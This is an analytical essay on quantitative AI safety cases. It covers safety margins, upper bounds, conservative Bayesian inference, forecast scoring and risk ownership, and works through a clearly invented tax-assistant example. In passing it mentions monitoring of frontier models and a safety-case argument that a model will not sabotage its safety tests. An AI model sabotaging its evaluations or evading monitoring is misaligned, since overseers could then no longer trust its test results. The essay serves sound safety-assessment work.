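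OpenAI's precautions delayed training and used substantial computing power. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Part of this burden came from OpenAI's response to a security incident involving its models and the company Hugging Face.

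OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion to strengthen Astra's controls, the model would have spent another 25 days under weaker ones. Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse without having established that the model needed them.

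No test can rule out a danger completely, so under a "cannot rule out" standard someone must still decide how much doubt is enough. One way to decide is Page's rule, under which a company should add safeguards that cost $10 million and would prevent $500 million of harm in a dangerous model once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. A company that states this percentage can later check how often it acted on false alarms. Astra was not a false alarm, but a single case is little evidence about the policy.

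### Eight norms and their origins

The norms in the table combine existing practice with some new proposals.

| Norm | Origin |
|---|---|
| Report the mean, the median and an upper bound together | Adapted from the National Research Council and WHO |
| List every margin, its size and what it covers | The EU code asks for details of margins; the list is a new proposal |
| Cover each uncertainty once, and combine the margins jointly | Toxicology, including Gaylor and Kodell and the FSA report |
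| Let margins shrink as evidence accumulates | The benchmark dose |
| Start with cheap conservative checks and refine only what fails them | Adapted from the EU code's "lighter-touch" evaluations |
| Compare options by their means, and test catastrophic limits with upper bounds | The use of means comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser; the combination is a new proposal |
| Publish forecasts, and score overestimates and underestimates separately | OpenAI has published such comparisons; separate scoring is a new proposal |
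| Name who chose the level of caution and who bears its cost | Safety engineers name a risk owner; naming who pays is a new proposal |

### What to report

If a developer reports the mean, the median and a 95% upper bound, a board can use the figure relevant to its decision, and a reviewer can see how uncertain the developer is. The company's publicists will probably quote the median and its critics will quote the upper bound, but each side can at least check the other's figure. A more serious problem is that the mean of a very rare risk depends on extreme cases that nobody has measured. If the developer can't defend a mean, she should show how it changes under two or three assumptions about those cases, instead of choosing one assumption without disclosing it.

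She should list every margin alongside these figures. Safety engineers already keep hazard logs, which Feakins and colleagues describe as records of the dangers a team still has to deal with. A list of margins could work the same way, with each entry giving the margin's size, the doubt it covers, the evidence for it and the person who chose it. A board that saw "tenfold, for weak elicitation" and "fivefold, for skilled attackers" could ask whether both margins cover the same doubt. The list could also help attackers, since a large margin for failing safeguards suggests that the safeguards are weak, so she could give the full list to regulators and publish only the total.

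### Combining and revising margins

Stacked bounds usually overstate the risk, so the developer should combine the distributions instead. She rarely knows how the uncertainties are related, but she can run the calculation once assuming they are independent and once assuming they are strongly correlated. If the model passes both times or fails both times, she doesn't need to know more. If the results differ, the board knows to investigate how the uncertainties are related.

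Margins should shrink as evidence improves, so that developers benefit from gathering it. Toxicologists prefer the BMDL for the same reason, since it rewards a company for running a larger study. AI models also change, so a margin has to be able to grow again. The code's requirement to state when a justification stops holding can help with this. A developer could state in advance that its margin for elicitation will double if outside researchers find a prompting method that raises test scores by more than 10%. Companies will still prefer research that is likely to narrow a margin, as Finkel expected, so a regulator could choose some of the studies itself.

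Detailed risk calculations are expensive, so it makes sense to start with a crude one that tends to overestimate the risk. Suppose a crude check costs $10,000, a full analysis costs $500,000, and eight models out of ten pass the crude check. Analysing all ten fully would cost $5 million, whereas screening them first and analysing only the two that fail would cost $1.1 million. The code similarly uses lighter tests throughout a model's life and a deeper assessment when their results call for it, but the lighter tests need not be conservative. As Collman and colleagues point out, a model that fails a dangerous task may only have lacked a better prompt. A conservative check would assume that the model can do the task and test whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

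### Making the decision and checking it later

When a board chooses between two models, or between a model and the service it would replace, it should compare their mean risk estimates, because comparing upper bounds would favour whichever option people have studied longest. A limit on catastrophic harm, by contrast, is meant to keep the chance of exceeding an acceptable level small. The developer should compare the upper bound of her risk estimate with the limit if the limit has no safety margin built in, and her mean estimate if it does. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to state whether it includes a margin.

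This test may be impossible to pass for the largest risks, because no feasible amount of testing would bring the upper bound below the limit. The board would then have to rely on other evidence, release the model in stages or wait. Critics could fairly call that a hidden ban on advanced models, but the alternative is to approve a model that nobody can show meets the limit. A board that wants to do this should say openly that it is approving the model without that evidence.

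Developers should publish their forecasts before release and later report how many were too high, how many were too low, and by how much. An average error alone doesn't show which way the forecasts missed. For each risk with defined tiers, the code already requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Outsiders could score these forecasts if companies published them.

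A good forecast can score badly if the company acts on it. If a company predicts many attacks, strengthens its safeguards in response and then sees few, its forecast will look much too high. The company should therefore record which safeguards each forecast assumed, and score quantities it can still measure, such as how often attackers get past a particular filter. Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored, and a good record on common failures is little evidence that those forecasts are accurate.

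Someone should be responsible for how cautious a risk estimate is. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers expect a named *risk owner* to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The risk owner should also record who loses if the estimate is too high and who is harmed if it is too low. In the code's preamble, signatories recognise the value of safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting beneficial medical uses, but they don't have to report how many biologists a filter turns away. A risk owner may become too cautious for fear of blame, like the FDA staff who feared another thalidomide. Publishing the losses from delay alongside the risk would give the risk owner some protection after approving a model and some reason to hesitate before blocking one.

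### An invented safety-case fragment

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for safety cases, in which an argument links each claim to its evidence. The following example uses this format for a common, correctable failure. All its details are invented.

A company wants to replace its AI assistant, which answers employees' tax questions, with a new model that will also serve self-employed people. A failure is an answer that would lead someone to break tax law. The company's staff can find and correct up to 20 failures per 100,000 conversations before anyone files a wrong return.

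The developer replays 30,000 past conversations with the new model, and an automated grader flags no failures. The simple 95% bound of 3/*n* is 10 per 100,000. But when she plants 1,000 known failures among other replies, the grader catches only 800. It misses 20% of failures, so her test is worth only 24,000 perfectly graded conversations, and the bound rises to

3 / (0.8 × 30,000) = 12.5 per 100,000.

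She also doesn't know how the new customers will change the failure rate. In the company's earlier launches, the rate in use was above the rate in testing as often as below it, and in about one launch in twenty it was more than three times the rate in testing. She therefore uses a lognormal multiplier with a median of 1 and a 95% upper bound of 3.

As a quick first check, she multiplies the two bounds and gets about 37 per 100,000. This is above the limit of 20, so she does the joint calculation. She assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. A computer repeatedly draws a failure rate that fits the test results, draws a multiplier, and multiplies them. The joint 95% bound is about 18.

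| Part of the safety case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant will fail in at most 20 of 100,000 conversations, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | No flagged failures in 30,000 replayed conversations; the grader caught 800 of 1,000 planted failures |
| Correction | Divide by 0.8 for missed failures |
| Margin for the limited test | Raises the bound to three times the mean |
| Margin for new customers | Median multiplier 1, 95% upper bound 3 |
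| Result per 100,000 | Median 2.7, mean 5.2, joint 95% upper bound 18 |
| Limit | 20, with no margin included |
| No longer valid if | The company changes the model or opens the service to other groups |
| Level of caution chosen by | The head of product risk |
| Cost if too cautious | Self-employed people wait for the service |
| Cost if not cautious enough | Customers pay fines |

The assistant passes, and its mean of 5.2 also compares well with the old one, which fails in 8 of 100,000 conversations.

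She has not added a margin for the grader, because 1,000 planted failures are enough to measure how often it misses failures of that kind. But real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones. If the grader misses half of them, the joint bound rises to 29 and the claim fails. The claim holds only if the grader misses fewer than about 27%. A reviewer can see this in the table and ask for a manual check of a sample of ordinary replies.

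The developer could also run more tests. If she replays another 35,000 conversations and the grader again flags none, the joint bound falls to about 8 per 100,000. Even the crude product of the two bounds falls to 17, so she no longer needs the joint calculation to pass. When tests cost this little, running more of them is better than arguing over statistics. But the margin for new customers stays at 3, because replaying old conversations gives her no information about people who haven't used the service yet.

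Suppose careful checks after launch find 9 failures in the first 100,000 conversations. Her median and mean were too low, but the failure rate was below her upper bound. The company should record all three results. One launch is little evidence of whether its bounds are well calibrated, but over 20 launches it should expect about one failure rate above the 95% bound. If five are above it, the bounds are too low, and if none are after 100 launches, the bounds are probably too high.

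### Conservative Bayesian inference

The joint calculation assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test, which the developer probably doesn't believe. She may have good reasons to expect a low rate, but no basis for giving an exact probability to each possible rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state a limited belief, such as "I am 50% confident that the failure rate is below this value", instead of a full probability distribution. She then considers every distribution consistent with that belief and uses the one least favorable to her claim. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers developed the method for safety-critical software, and some of them have applied it to self-driving cars.

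In the example, suppose half of the company's earlier models failed in at most 1 of 100,000 replayed conversations, so the developer is 50% confident that the new model does too. The model must fail in at most 6.7 of 100,000 replayed conversations to stay within the limit of 20 per 100,000 even if new customers triple the failure rate.

The least favourable distribution puts her 50% confidence at exactly 1 per 100,000, because a good model with that rate is the least likely to produce a clean test. It puts the other 50% just above 6.7, because a bad model with that rate is the hardest to detect. With 30,000 conversations and a grader that misses 20% of failures, the chance of a clean test is about 79% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. Her confidence that the model is good enough is therefore

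(0.5 × 0.79) / (0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 80%.

In general, if her initial confidence is *θ*, *L*₁ is the chance of a clean test at the lower rate and *L*₂ is the chance at the higher one, her final confidence is at least

*θL*₁ / (*θL*₁ + (1 − *θ*)*L*₂).

| Initial confidence in a rate of at most 1 per 100,000 | After 30,000 clean conversations | After 65,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
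| 10% | 30% | 68% | 91% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Under the formula, the number of clean conversations someone needs to reach 95% confidence depends on how confident they are at the start. A colleague who starts at 90% needs about 16,500, the developer needs about 65,000, and a sceptic who starts at 10% needs about 113,000. If the company can run about 113,000 conversations and all of them are clean, all three people will reach at least 95%, so they don't have to settle whose starting confidence was right.

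An assessor who starts with no confidence in the lower rate gets a final confidence of zero, however many clean tests she runs, because all her belief could be in rates just above the limit, which even a very long test can't rule out completely. The method therefore needs evidence from outside the test, such as the record of earlier models, and a company could exaggerate that evidence.

Nobody believes the least favourable distribution either. If a developer uses it at every step of a safety case and multiplies the results, she is again stacking conservative assumptions. In the example she has already done this to some extent by assuming that new customers triple the failure rate. The method suits a claim about a single measured rate much better than a long argument. It also helps little with very rare catastrophes, since supporting a limit of one in 10 million would require tens of millions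 of conversations without a failure.

### Numbers that someone can adjust

Critics of numerical safety cases object that companies will adjust the inputs until a model passes. The invented example would be easy to manipulate. If the developer had chosen 4 instead of 3 as the upper bound for the effect of new customers, the joint bound would have been 22 rather than 18, and the assistant would have failed. An employee who wanted to launch the assistant could probably find reasons to prefer 3.

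The same employee could describe a weak argument as strong, but a number gives reviewers something specific to dispute. The company can make manipulation harder by fixing the margins, the limit and the method before anyone sees the test results, as Williams and colleagues did when they registered their prediction for GPT-5.4. It can also run enough tests that the choice matters less. After 65,000 clean conversations, the joint bound would be about 10 even with the higher multiplier.

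These norms don't work if the company controls every input and publishes only the result. An outside reviewer would need access to the data behind the multiplier of 3 and the power to replace that multiplier. When an input is an expert judgment with no data behind it, the reviewer can only show how much the conclusion depends on that judgment.

### Putting a number on confidence in an argument

Many claims in an AI safety case don't resemble a failure rate. For example, an argument that a model won't sabotage its safety tests can rest on claims about the model, the monitoring and the staff, and no test gives a probability for the whole argument. Feakins and colleagues note that most analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative, and that engineers in other industries accept qualitative arguments too.

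Reviewers can use rough probabilities to expose a weak safety case, though it would be a mistake to demand precise ones. Suppose a case depends on three claims all being true, and reviewers think each has about a 10% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most 30%, the sum of the three. This limit holds however the claims are related, so reviewers don't need to estimate a correlation. A company that calls its overall confidence "very high" would have to explain why the 10% figures are wrong.

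The chance that a safety case is wrong can also matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake, so more work on the original calculation would hardly reduce it.

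If reviewers can't agree even on rough numbers, the company should report the disagreement and be cautious in the deployment decision. It could limit who has access, keep the ability to withdraw the model, or wait for evidence on the claim that reviewers trust least. Even if no one gives a number, a board that approves the model has still judged the argument good enough.

### Training people to argue for safety

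Ryan Greenblatt has a different worry, according to Feakins and colleagues. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" on the people who write them, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to show that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Other critics fear that once a company has one convincing safety case, it will stop testing.

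Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They criticise AI safety cases that developers write only at the end of development to justify a release. They propose starting earlier, so that engineers use the safety case to look for hazards while they can still change the design. This would help with problems a company can fix during training, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. A team that has spent a year on an argument may be even less willing to abandon it.

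Some AI safety researchers have suggested that companies also write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have considered and rejected this method, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history is a reason for care, but it doesn't show that a risk case would be useless for AI, where the people who write the safety case often work for the company that wants to release the model.

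For its risk reports, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, to state when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, and to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. But the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required if a report covers models that cross the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The company's oversight trust can also request a review at other times.

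A board can check for advocacy with less effort by asking the team writing the safety case, before testing starts, to write down which results would make them recommend against release. If the team can't name any, the board should get its advice from someone else.
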